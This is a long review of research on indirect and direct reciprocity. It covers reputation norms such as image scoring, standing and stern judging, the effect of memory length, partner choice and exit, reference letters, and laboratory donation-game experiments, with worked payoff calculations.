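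In a common version of copying, a learner picks a role model at random and compares payoffs. If the role model earned x more, the learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where β measures how strongly payoffs matter. With β = 1, the learner has a 73% chance of copying a role model who earned 1 more and a 50% chance of copying one who earned the same. Occasionally someone tries a random strategy, which is called a mutation.

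A strategy that satisfies every equilibrium condition can still fail under this process. It may do well when everyone uses it but badly when only one person does, so it never spreads. Random drift may also replace it with another strategy that earns exactly as much. In a population of 50, a mutant strategy that does as well as the usual one has a one in 50 chance of eventually taking over. Indifferent players can uphold an equilibrium indefinitely in Takahashi's model, but drift can undermine it in an evolving population.

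### Image scoring

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring in 1998. As Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) explain in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, each player's score rises by one whenever he helps and falls by one whenever he refuses, and donors help only recipients with a positive score. The score contains only first-order information, but it covers the player's whole life. Many later models keep only the latest action, so a player is good if he has just helped and bad if he has just refused.

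Donors won't always know a stranger's score. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, cooperation requires the probability q of knowing it to exceed c/b, where c is what the donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains. Suppose that everybody is a discriminator, who refuses to help known defectors but helps everyone else, and that each person is a donor once and a recipient once per round. A discriminator then earns b − c. A lone defector gives up nothing and receives b only when the donor doesn't know his score, so he earns (1 − q)b on average. He does worse than the discriminators if (1 − q)b < b − c, which simplifies to q > c/b.

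With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know more than a third of the scores. The condition resembles the earlier one on patience, d ≥ c/b, because Bob's defection goes unpunished if his next partner hasn't heard of it, just as it would if he had no next partner.

Real populations also contain people who help everyone. Xia and colleagues compare all three types, assuming that discriminators know every score and regard each other as good. Discriminators then earn more than unconditional helpers as long as there are defectors, because discriminators don't give to defectors. Once the defectors have died out, the two remaining types behave identically, and their shares change only by chance. If unconditional helpers drift above two thirds of the population, again with b = 3 and c = 1, a new defector earns more than anyone else.

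Even that assumption is too favourable to image scoring, because it ignores what punishers lose by refusing to help, an objection Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised in 2001. A refusal saves the refuser c but loses them qb on average, so refusing a bad recipient benefits the refuser only if q is less than c/b. But keeping defectors out requires q to be greater than c/b.

Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in 2003 that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable when people make mistakes. Because of mistakes, somebody always has a bad score, so discriminators keep harming themselves by refusing to help, while unconditional helpers do not. The standing rule can be stable under the same conditions.

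### Standing and the leading eight

Standing is one of several ways to take the recipient's reputation into account. Under all four rules in the table, observers think well of a donor who helps a good recipient and badly of one who refuses. The rules differ only when the recipient is bad.

| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
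| Standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

All of these norms except image scoring require second-order information, here the recipient's reputation at the time. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa also let observers consider the donor's own previous reputation, which makes the norm third-order. With two possible reputations for each party and two possible actions, observers have eight situations to judge and 256 ways of judging them. Donors have 16 possible rules for when to help. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, count 2,080 distinct combinations of judging and helping rules, after removing those that only swap the labels "good" and "bad". Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that eight of these combinations, known as the leading eight, can sustain full cooperation.

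The eight norms agree on most points. Anyone who helps a good recipient becomes good, anyone who refuses one becomes bad, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. An offender can therefore regain a good reputation with one gift to a good person, whereas he might need m gifts if observers judged him on his last m actions. The norms differ over a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. Observers can judge the donor good or bad in each case, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 norms. Standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the donor's earlier reputation.

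Under these norms a viewer sees only a single word, good or bad. The word describes only the latest action, but the verdict on that action depended on the recipient's reputation, which came from an earlier verdict. One word can therefore stand in for a longer history, as long as everyone judged each action the same way.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everybody agrees about each person's reputation. Christian Hilbe and co-authors let each observer form a private opinion and sometimes make mistakes. Murase and Hilbe build on that work and explain why only some of Ohtsuki and Iwasa's eight norms work when observers disagree.

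Suppose Carol wrongly thinks Bob is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good, and Alice helps him. Under the standing rule, everyone thinks well of Alice, including Carol, because helping is good whoever receives it. Under stern judging, Carol now thinks badly of Alice too, for helping someone she considers bad. If Alice had refused to help Bob, Carol would have approved and everyone else would have disapproved.

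Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor, whatever she does, unless exactly one of them makes a mistake. If they disagree about a share x of people, and e is the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake in a given judgement, they disagree after the next judgement with probability x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e. This equals x only when x is one half. However rare mistakes are, the two observers eventually agree only half the time, as they would by chance.

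Four of the leading eight norms, including standing, limit the damage from disagreements between observers, because a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. These four produce the most cooperation when opinions are private. Under two others, observers judge that donor bad, but a bad donor can become good by helping a bad recipient, which sometimes brings observers back into agreement. Stern judging and one stricter norm lack both features, and Murase and Hilbe found that neither can maintain cooperation.

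### How complex a norm must be

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, let observers also consider the recipient's previous reputation, which allows 2¹⁶ (65,536) norms. They measured a norm's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical expression for a good verdict. Image scoring needs one term (the donor helped), standing needs two (the donor helped, or the recipient is bad), and stern judging needs four (the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad).

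In their simulations, everyone in a population of 50 used the same norm and shared the same public reputations, while the rules for when to help evolved. With a benefit of b = 5, a cost of c = 1 and error rates of 1%, stern judging led to donations in more than 90% of encounters. None of the more complex norms did better, so the extra step of history was unnecessary. Standing did much worse once donors could also consider the recipient's previous reputation.

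Murase and Hilbe got a very different result when opinions were private and norms competed against each other. They ran about 550 million simulations, each with a million donation games, to test all 2,080 third-order norms in a population of 50. Average cooperation stayed below 20%, and it was close to zero when they allowed only second-order norms.

Standing failed because it could not spread in a population of defectors. Most refusals there are refusals to help other defectors, and under standing such a refusal counts as good even if the refuser is bad. The few people who use standing therefore see many defectors as good and help them. Under a norm that Murase and Hilbe call L1, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient is good afterwards only if he was good before. Defectors then look bad, and L1 can spread. But once L1 has replaced the defectors, unconditional helpers drift in, and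 defectors return to exploit them.

When Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups whose members played together and mostly copied each other, cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of benefits and error rates. A few groups of defectors always survived, which stopped unconditional helpers from taking over the population. The norm L1 often sustained the cooperation. When only second-order norms were available, cooperation usually stayed below 50%, even in grouped populations.

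How much information a norm must use therefore depends on whether people share their opinions. If they do, second-order information is enough, and stern judging works very well. If they don't, stern judging is among the worst of the eight norms, and cooperation needs both third-order information and some separation into groups. Similarly, in the equilibrium models, second-order records helped when both partners could see them but could do harm when each saw a private sample.

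### A window of five actions

In Xia and colleagues' model, a discriminator judges a recipient by his last five actions instead of by a single verdict. The discriminator marks each action as good or bad under one of the four rules in the table, but uses the other party's previous action instead of that party's reputation. The recipient's score is 0.165 times the mark for the latest action plus 0.835 times the average of all five. These weights come from an earlier experiment and make the latest action count about twice as much as each of the others. The discriminator helps if the score is above a threshold.

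Players on a grid met their eight neighbours and copied the successful ones. Under image scoring and shunning, a strict threshold destroyed cooperation because discriminators began to refuse each other. Under standing, a lenient threshold undermined cooperation because defectors collected good marks by refusing other defectors, as in Murase and Hilbe's simulations, and lenient discriminators then helped them. Stern judging again did worst, even though observers could not disagree about what anyone had done. It supported cooperation only when the threshold was lenient and b was at least about nine times c.

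Showing more entries therefore did not make up for an inaccurate rule for judging them. Xia and colleagues used a five-action window throughout, so their results do not show whether five actions are better than one.

### Reactive strategies between fixed partners

The effect of history length is easier to isolate when two people keep meeting and cannot leave each other, because neither needs to know about third parties. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) study this case using reactive-n strategies, which give a probability of cooperating after each possible sequence of the partner's last n actions. These strategies use first-order information, and n corresponds to the window m. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is a reactive-1 strategy.

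Glynatsi and colleagues look for what they call partner strategies. A player using one never defects first, and no opponent can earn more against that player than by always cooperating. Payoffs are undiscounted averages over infinitely many rounds.

For n = 1 in the donation game, let p(D) be the probability that Alice cooperates after Bob defects. If Bob always defects, he earns p(D)b per round, while mutual cooperation would bring him b − c. Defection does not pay if

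p(D) ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Alice can forgive a defection up to two thirds of the time. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at exactly this maximum rate.

For n = 2, Alice needs a probability for each of four histories. Write p(CD) for the case in which Bob cooperated two rounds ago and defected in the last round, p(DC) for the reverse order, and p(DD) for two defections. After two cooperative actions she always cooperates. If Bob alternates between defecting and cooperating, he receives b with probability p(DC) in one round and p(CD) in the next, and pays c once. Over the two rounds he earns (p(CD) + p(DC))b − c, compared with 2(b − c) for honesty. Together with the condition for constant defection, this gives

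(p(CD) + p(DC))/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and p(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Alice must refuse at least one sixth of the time on average after a single visible defection, and at least one third of the time after two. The first condition depends only on the average, so she can refuse a third of the time in the round after the defection and not at all in the next, or the reverse.

Glynatsi and colleagues prove that Bob can't gain by trying anything cleverer than these two patterns. Alice responds only to Bob's last n actions, so he gains nothing by considering anything else, even if his memory is longer than hers. For n = 2, this leaves 16 fixed rules to check, of which only constant defection and strict alternation matter. For n = 3, there are five patterns to check.

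The conditions are simpler if Alice considers only how many of Bob's last n actions were defections. Each defection must lower her probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), which in the example is one third for n = 1, one sixth for n = 2 and one ninth for n = 3. Since a defection stays visible for n rounds, it must provoke at least c/b refusals on average whatever n is, though a longer memory lets Alice spread them over more rounds.

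Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who started as defectors, with b twice as large as c in the baseline. As n rose from 1 to 3, cooperation increased clearly when strategies could respond to the order of a partner's actions, but much less when they could respond only to the number of defections. Cooperation was high only when partner strategies were common.

The strategies that survived best were those that punished a defection more if it happened in the most recent round than if it happened one round earlier, although the equilibrium condition treats the two cases alike. Random mutations produce players who almost always cooperate after a history without defections. Among these players, prompt punishment was more robust.

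Some of the gain from longer memory may come from the way mutations work in the model. As n grows, partner strategies take up more of the strategy space relative to strategies that sustain mutual defection, so a mutant with random probabilities is more likely to land near a partner strategy. People who choose their rules deliberately would not benefit in this way.

### When a longer memory helps

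In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) find that the value of a longer memory depends on how long relationships last. In their model, players on a network play a repeated donation game with each neighbour and tend to copy neighbours who do well. Longer memories make cooperation easier to achieve in endless games without errors. Longer memories lose this advantage when a relationship is likely to end soon, because the players have too little history to use.

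It also matters whose actions players remember. On a network where cooperation in one-off games needs b to be more than 10 times c, endless repetition without errors lowers the threshold to 3.4 times c if players respond only to their partner's last action, and to 1.9 times c if they also take account of their own, by Sun and colleagues' formulas.

Errors reduce these benefits. When players follow fixed rules based only on the partner's last action, any error rate above zero cancels the whole benefit of endless repetition. For example, after one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting because each copies the other's last action. Over many mistakes, they cooperate only half the time. Players who also remember their own last action do better when errors are rare and relationships long, but worse when errors are frequent or relationships short. Frequent errors also weaken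 strategies with longer memories.

A longer memory may still help in a noisy relationship, because someone who defects after a long run of cooperation is more likely to have done so by mistake than someone who has defected several times in a row.

### Memory of payoffs

The players in Glynatsi and colleagues' 2024 simulations remember at most three of a partner's actions, but the copying process assumes they know each other's average payoffs over all rounds and partners. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, examine what happens without this memory of average payoffs. Their players respond to the partner's last action. In the most extreme version, a learner deciding whether to copy another player compares only the payoffs each received in their last round.

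Suppose that relationships are long and everyone except one permanent defector plays a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. In their last round, the others almost always earned b − c, while the defector earned b if his partner forgave him and 0 otherwise. If learners always copy whoever earned more in that round, the defector looks successful whenever his partner has just forgiven him. Cooperation is therefore stable only if p(D), the probability of forgiving a defection, is below one half, whatever the size of b. With full payoff memory, the limit is 1 − c/b, which rises towards one as b grows.

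In simulations with full payoff memory, players cooperated 52% of the time when b was 3 times c and 98% of the time when it was 10 times c. When they remembered only the last payoff, the rates fell to 37% and 51%. At the higher benefit, it also took an average of 798 mutants before cooperators replaced a population of defectors with last-payoff memory, compared with 159 with full memory.

A slightly longer payoff memory removed most of the difference. If learners average two payoffs and b is more than twice c, a defector looks better than the others only if he was forgiven both times, so the limit on p(D) rises to about 0.71, the square root of one half. When learners remembered two or three payoffs, cooperation came close to its level under full memory. This result concerns how much experience people need to recognise a successful strategy, and it does not show how many of a partner's actions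 they need to see.

### Deterrence and forgiveness

A long window of past actions slows the recovery of cooperation after a single defection. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, illustrate this with a scripted simulation in which two players follow a fixed formula and do not learn. Each responds to a moving average of the other's past actions. One player cuts his contribution from 15 to 5 in round 10, then returns to 15 in round 11. With a window of one, the pair cooperate fully again by round 13. With a window of five, the other player's negative response lasts until round 15. With a window of ten, it lasts until round 20, and cooperation has still only partly recovered. Pant and Yu also list a window of three but report no separate result for it.

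They conclude that longer windows deter better but forgive more slowly, and that two to four rounds give the best balance. The simulation shows the slower forgiveness but doesn't test deterrence, because neither player ever weighs whether to defect. The recommended range also lacks direct support, since their larger set of simulations used windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds.

Both effects can be calculated in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose that each of two fixed partners sees the other's last m rounds and refuses with probability one sixth for each defection visible there, so that refusal is certain at six. If Bob defects once on purpose and then cooperates again, he saves 1 but is refused m/6 times on average, losing 3 each time. If he defects by mistake and both players keep to the rule, each refusal also counts as a defection and provokes another m/6 refusals on average.

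| Window | Bob's loss from one deliberate defection | Further defections after one mistake, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | No limit, as the pair can become stuck in mutual defection |

A window of one round does not deter Bob from defecting, because he loses less than the 1 he saves. A window of three deters him, and each mistake leads to only one more defection. A window of five adds unnecessary deterrence and makes mistakes five times as damaging.

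The trade-off arises because the players react equally strongly to each visible defection, however long the window is. If they refused half the time after a defection in the last round and ignored earlier rounds, a window of one would deter Bob exactly as well as the window of three does here, and mistakes would cause no more defections. A longer window deters defection more only if people do not soften their response to each visible defection, and then it also makes their mistakes harder to repair.

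## Theory when players can choose, refuse or leave partners

With assigned partners, Alice can punish Bob only by defecting on him. This spoils her own record, and in the earlier example with a window of one action, she loses more than she saves. If she can refuse to deal with him, she loses nothing today or later, because her last recorded action is still a gift. Her next partner, Carol, doesn't need to know anything about Bob.

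First-order information can therefore sustain more cooperation when people choose their partners. In Roberts's simulations, donors in groups of 100 saw only whether a recipient had given the last time he was a donor, and each gift was worth twice as much to the recipient as the donor gave up. When the program assigned recipients, donors gave 52% of the time. When donors could pass over candidates until they found one who had given last time, they gave 96% of the time. Donors with assigned recipients gave slightly more often to those who had refused last time than to those who had given, while donors who could choose gave almost only to those who had given.

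Second-order information made little difference once people could choose their partners. The standing rule, which excuses those who refuse a bad recipient, raised cooperation with assigned partners to 85%. With chosen partners, cooperation reached 96% with or without the rule. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) describes a staying rule, under which observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. This has an effect similar to refusing a partner, but the observers must know that the recipient is bad, whereas Carol doesn't have to know whom Alice turned away.

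In Roberts's model, donors could search without penalty and sampled almost the whole group before settling for a bad candidate. When he let choosiness evolve along with generosity, only about half the population became choosy, and cooperation averaged 88%. It fell to 80% when each rejection halved a donor's chance of acting in that round, and to 72% when each one cut it to a tenth. In groups of four, where donors had hardly anyone to choose from, cooperation was 71% with no penalty for rejection.

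### When refusal works as a punishment

Refusal deters Bob only if it leaves him worse off. If he can immediately find another partner who knows nothing about him and treats him just as well, he loses nothing. Refusing him must also be in Alice's interest, or she won't do it.

Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, designed two experimental games that differ in whether a threat to refuse a partner is credible. In both, mutual cooperation pays each player 5, a lone defector gets 7, a lone cooperator loses 6, and anyone who stays out gets 0. Under mutual defection, each player loses 1 in the first game and gains 1 in the second. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will defect. In the first game she prefers to stay out, so her threat to refuse him is credible. In the second she does better to play and defect, although staying out would hurt Bob more. If Bob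 believed the threat anyway, it could keep him cooperating for most of a ten-round relationship. Hauk suggests that a player might make the threat more believable by staying out in the first round, which shows a willingness to give up the small profit from mutual defection.

*Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reviews models of populations in which players may abstain from the game. Cooperators, defectors and abstainers can coexist if abstaining has a higher payoff than mutual defection, though their numbers usually rise and fall in an endless cycle.

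Alice's choice is harder if Bob may have reformed. If he gives with probability p, she earns 3p − 1 on average by dealing honestly with him. If nobody else is available, she should turn him away only if p is below one third. If Carol is available and certain to give, Alice can earn 2 with her, so she does better by passing over Bob unless he is also certain to give. Good alternatives therefore reduce what a player loses by refusing a partner.

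Cooperation can succeed even when only some people know that Bob is a defector. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Optional Interactions and Private Information* (Olejarz, Ghang and Nowak, 2015), people accept any game unless they know the other player is a defector. Each time a defector exploits a cooperator, he loses some of his social ties and has fewer chances to exploit people later. Cooperation succeeds if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough. Those who have heard about Bob refuse to play with him, whereas under the norms for assigned partners, observers who disagreed about him could also come to disagree about Alice.

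### Leaving a partner when nobody has a record

Partner choice also helps people who want to cheat. Borrowers can default and move to another city, and workers can shirk and then quit. *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2006) studies the case most favourable to cheats. After every round, either partner can end the relationship and meet a random stranger, who learns nothing about the past, so the window is m = 0.

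If everyone cooperated with new partners from the first round, Bob could cheat each one and leave. He would earn 1 + g in every round, while honest people earned 1. New partnerships must therefore start out less profitable. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara construct an equilibrium that begins with T rounds they call the trust-building phase. Both partners defect in these rounds, and build trust by staying together. They then cooperate for as long as both live. If either partner deviates from this pattern, the other leaves.

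To find how long the phase must be, let d be a player's chance of surviving to the next round, with no other reason to discount the future. A pair survives together with probability d². Suppose Bob has reached the cooperative phase and considers cheating. He gains g today. If his partner would have died before the next round anyway, he would have needed a new one in any case, and cheating costs him nothing more. If both would have survived, he has exchanged an established partnership for a new one, and for T rounds he earns 0 instead of 1. The first of those rounds counts for d², the second for d⁴, and so on, because the old partnership might have ended in the meantime. Cheating does not pay if

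g ≤ d² + d⁴ + … + d²ᵀ.

This is Osborne's condition for a punishment of T rounds of mutual defection between fixed partners, except that d² replaces d. Bob also faces T rounds of mutual defection, but with a stranger who doesn't know he defected. The stranger faces them too, as does every honest person whose partner has died.

Each term on the right is less than 1, so T must be larger than g. The condition does not include l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. With assigned partners and first-order records, cooperation often depended on whether l was larger than g. Here Bob's victim can leave, so nobody has to be willing to damage their own good record to punish him.

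Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give an example in which mutual cooperation gives each player 6.1 and mutual defection gives each 2.1, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Each player survives a round with probability 0.96, so both partners survive with probability of about 0.92. A player who cheats gains 3.9, then loses 4 in each round of the next trust-building phase. If that phase lasts one round, the expected loss is about 3.69, slightly too little to deter cheating. If it lasts two rounds, the expected loss is about 7.08, which is more than enough. However, the two-round phase lowers everyone's average lifetime payoff to about 5.50, compared with 6.1 if people could cooperate from the start.

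A mixed population can do better. Suppose some people are ready to cooperate after one round and others after two. When the two kinds meet, the second kind exploits the first in round two, and the partnership ends. The risk of such a meeting makes a new partnership less attractive to a cheat, so the trust-building phase can be shorter. By the model's formulas, the two kinds do equally well in this example when about nine in ten people looking for a partner are of the first kind, and the average payoff is then about 5.73. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008; journal version 2009) likewise finds that mixed equilibria contain people who cooperate earlier than anyone does in a uniform one.

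### One fact about the last partnership

Even a very small record can shorten the phase of low payoffs. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2008) adds a letter that one partner can give the other at the end of each round. A new partner can check that the letter exists but can't verify anything written in it. The letter is valid for one round, so it depends only on what the most recent partner chose to do.

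In this equilibrium, partners exchange letters after every round in which both cooperated. A new pair cooperates immediately if both hold letters, and otherwise first defects for the usual T rounds. Partners must not write letters during those rounds, because otherwise a cheat could sit through one round, collect a letter and exploit the next partner who held one.

A cheat now loses his letter as well as his partner, and an honest person whose partner dies may skip the phase. In the example above, with T still at two, about 43% of people looking for a partner would hold letters. Both members would hold one in about 18% of new pairs, and the average payoff would rise from 5.50 to about 5.61.

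The gain is small because newcomers arrive without letters. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues note that if newcomers also had letters, every honest person would always hold one. With the same payoffs, the threat of a single round of mutual defection for anyone without a letter would then be enough to deter cheating, because a cheat would gain 3.9 and lose about 3.99. Honest people would cooperate from their first meeting and earn the full 6.1. This works only if a cheat cannot pass as a newcomer.

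In the 2008 version, the writer of a letter neither gains nor loses by writing it, so the system, like Takahashi's equilibrium, depends on people who are indifferent between their options. The published article, *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with reference letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2012), shows that partners may provide letters voluntarily even at some loss to themselves.

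Although the letter is a kind of one-entry history, it records a joint result. If Bob cheats Alice, she has no reason to write him a letter, but she also depends on him for her own. A first-order record of her last action, by contrast, would show that she had cooperated.

### Which strategies evolve

These equilibria show that cooperation can survive when people are free to leave, although it starts slowly. They do not show whether a population would cooperate more if nobody could leave. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases by simulating populations of 100 players in a donation game. Strategies were small programs that could respond to a partner's actions in almost any way. New partners again knew nothing about each other.

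Across all the benefits and continuation probabilities that Graser and colleagues tried, players cooperated 42% more on average when they could leave. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact number, because it depends on their decision to stop at a benefit of six times the cost. But the option to leave never reduced cooperation. The highest average for any combination was 78.5%.

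Two strategies, g₁ and c₁, help to explain the result. Players using either one defect in the first round with a new partner and cooperate from the second. If the partner then defects, a g₁ player stays and defects for the rest of the relationship, while a c₁ player leaves. The table compares the strategies' average payoffs per round, calculated from the model with b = 3, c = 1 and an 80% chance that a pair continues unless someone leaves.

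| Population | Conditional cooperators earn | Permanent defectors earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all g₁ | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Nearly all c₁ | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Half g₁, half permanent defectors | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Half c₁, half permanent defectors | 1.06 | 0.35 |

A rare defector does much better among c₁ players, who leave him free to exploit somebody else, than among g₁ players, who stay and defect, so that he gains nothing. When defectors are common, leaving works better. Pairs of c₁ players stay together while mixed pairs break up, so c₁ players spend about 74% of their rounds with each other, although they make up only half the population. Biologists call this assortment. The g₁ players spend half their rounds with defectors, as they would by chance. Graser and colleagues prove that wherever cooperation ends up prevailing over permanent defection, players who punish by leaving do better than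 those who punish by defecting.

Cooperation still sometimes breaks down. As in reputation models, players who never punish can drift into a cooperative population without lowering their own payoff, and defectors then exploit them. Assortment makes this breakdown less likely because it limits what defectors gain while some c₁ players remain.

The option to leave also helps populations escape universal defection. When everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves earns the same as the rest, so this strategy can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a c₁ player loses nothing against those who leave after one round, and when two c₁ players meet, they stay together and start to cooperate. Populations without the option to leave can also escape, but only if relationships last long enough.

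Graser and colleagues assume that players make no mistakes. A c₁ player who defected by accident would lose his partner at once and have to start again, while g₁ players would remain stuck together in mutual defection. The simulations do not show how often either would happen in practice.

### Competition to be chosen

So far, Bob has only needed to be honest enough for somebody to accept him. If people compare candidates, he may have to be more generous than his rivals. Roberts, who called this competition "competitive altruism" in 1998, notes that the most cooperative individuals are the most sought after as long-term partners. This gives people a reason to be generous. *Runaway Competition* explains that individuals compete because help given to one leaves less for others, and that actively helping may make an individual more attractive to those who have help to give.

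In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated how such competition could develop. Each individual inherits a level of cooperativeness and of choosiness, which is the least cooperativeness it will accept from a partner. Neither level changes in response to a partner's behaviour. According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, partners can continue or "divorce" after each round, and if they divorce, each gets a new partner at random. Repeated divorces reduce an individual's payoff.

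McNamara and colleagues found that the level of cooperation depends critically on how much individuals differ, and that processes such as mutation have to maintain those differences. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose half of all potential partners contribute 4 per round and half contribute 6, and that finding a new partner reduces a player's payoff by 3. Someone whose partner contributes 4 can expect 5 from a random replacement, a gain of 1 per round, so switching is worthwhile if more than three rounds remain. If the contributions are 4.9 and 5.1, the expected gain is 0.1 per round, and switching is worthwhile only if more than thirty rounds remain. If everybody contributes 5, there is no benefit to being choosy.

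When individuals differ in how cooperative they are, choosy ones leave the least cooperative partners, who are then worse off because they have to find new ones. Being more cooperative becomes worthwhile because it keeps partners from leaving. As cooperativeness rises, there are better partners to find, so choosiness becomes more beneficial too. This process could eliminate the differences it depends on if mutation or something similar did not restore them. Long lives strengthen the process because individuals have more time to benefit from a good partner.

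These individuals learn about a partner only by playing with him. A visible history would let them compare candidates beforehand, but the competition would then depend on what the history shows. Suppose it covers the last three rounds and marks each round only as "cooperated" or "defected". Three rounds of cooperation are then the best possible record, and Bob gains nothing by giving more than the minimum that counts as cooperation. If the history shows amounts instead, he can always try to give more than the others.

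### Three actions or three rounds?

When players can refuse partners, a history of someone's last few actions can keep an old defection on record, because a player whom everyone refuses takes no new actions to replace it. This problem does not arise when partners are assigned. A history can instead cover a fixed length of time, such as the last three rounds, so that the defection drops out even if nobody deals with the player.

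Suppose Bob cooperates in rounds 8 and 9 and defects in round 10. People will deal with him only if they see no defection. The table shows what they see at the start of each later round, with the oldest entry first. C means he cooperated, D means he defected, and a dash means nobody dealt with him that round. In the second column, other people deal with him anyway and he cooperates.

| Round | Last three actions, people deal with Bob | Last three actions, everyone refuses him | Last three rounds, everyone refuses him |
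|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | C C D | C C D | C C D |
| 12 | C D C | C C D | C D – |
| 13 | D C C | C C D | D – – |
| 14 | C C C | C C D | – – – |

If the window covers Bob's last three actions and everyone refuses to play with him, his record stays as it was in round 11, so he is excluded permanently. If the window covers the last three rounds, his defection drops out of the record after three rounds of exclusion, whatever anyone does.

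The permanent ban deters cheating only slightly better than three rounds of exclusion. With b = 3 and c = 1, an excluded person loses 2 per round. At d = 0.4, Bob saves 1 by cheating but loses about 1.33 in today's terms under a permanent ban, or about 1.25 if he is excluded for three rounds. The lowest d at which exclusion deters him is about 0.33 for the permanent ban and 0.34 for three rounds.

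The difference is much larger if people make mistakes. Suppose that 2% of an honest person's dealings go wrong and are recorded as defections. Under the action-counted window, 64% of honest people are permanently shut out within fifty dealings. Under the time-counted window, an honest person is excluded for an average of three rounds in every 53, or about 6% of the time.

Roberts's simulations avoid permanent exclusion because the program picks donors at random. A player with a bad record receives nothing but still gets a turn to give, and one gift restores the record. Roberts's result of 96% therefore applies where players can restore their records without anyone's consent. In a market where both sides must agree to deal, the same record of each player's last action could permanently exclude those whose last action was bad.

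With a time-counted window, people must decide how to treat someone whose record is blank. By round 14, Bob looks like a newcomer. If people refuse anyone without a history, he remains excluded even though his offence has disappeared, and real newcomers never get started. If they accept him, his exclusion lasts three rounds at most. It may be shorter, because the lenders in Bhaskar and Thomas's model are tempted to take a defaulter back shortly before his entry lapses. People could also deal cautiously with anyone whose record is blank, as in the trust-building phase, but then honest people returning after an absence would have to go through that phase too.

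## Experiments in which partners are assigned

In the experiments discussed here, a computer pairs anonymous participants, who play for real money and cannot refuse a partner. Some researchers found that seeing one past action made strangers more cooperative, while others found that seeing five made no difference.

### One past action

Bolton and colleagues had 192 students at Penn State University play their one-sided donation game for 14 rounds in sessions of 16. Each student was a donor seven times and a recipient seven times, and knew that no two people would meet twice. A donor could keep a sum of money or give it up, in which case the recipient got $1.25. The sum was $0.25 for half the participants and $0.75 for the rest.

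Some donors saw no information about the recipient. Others saw the recipient's last choice as a donor, to give or to keep (first-order information, m = 1). The rest saw that choice and also the last choice made as a donor by the person whom it had affected (second-order information).

| What donors saw | Value of c | Overall giving | Giving to those who last gave | Giving to those who last kept | What a gift brought back |
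|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.25 | 75% | – | – | – |
| Nothing | $0.75 | 19% | – | – | – |
| Last action | $0.25 | about 65% | 69% | 58% | $0.13 |
| Last action | $0.75 | about 35% | 43% | 30% | $0.16 |
| Last action and context | $0.25 | about 86% | 90% | 57% | $0.41 |
| Last action and context | $0.75 | about 44% | 60% | 31% | $0.36 |

The four approximate figures are estimates from the giving rates in the next two columns. The last column is the difference between those two rates, multiplied by $1.25. This is how much a gift raised the giver's expected income the next time the giver was a recipient.

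When giving was expensive, telling donors the recipient's last action nearly doubled giving, and adding context raised it further. Ranked by how much people gave, the six high-cost sessions were exactly in order of how much donors knew, which would happen by chance once in 90 times. When giving was cheap, knowing only the last action had no clear effect, and people gave slightly less than with no information. Bolton and colleagues suggest that if helping is cheap, more people may help on principle, whatever the recipient's record. Adding context still raised giving when it was cheap.

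Across all the conditions with records, donors gave 71.1% of the time to recipients who had last given and 37.4% of the time to those who had last kept. This comparison makes donors look more selective than they were because it pools sessions with two different costs of giving. When giving cost less, more recipients had a gift on record and donors were more generous to everybody. Within a single condition, the gap was only 11 to 13 points when donors saw the last action alone, and 29 to 33 points when they also saw its context.

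So people had little reason to be generous when others saw only their last action. A gift brought back 13 or 16 cents, less than the 25 or 75 cents it cost. The return exceeded the cost only in the condition with context and the lower cost, and that estimate depends on the roughly one in ten recipients there whose last action was to keep rather than give. In every condition, people who gave more tended to earn less.

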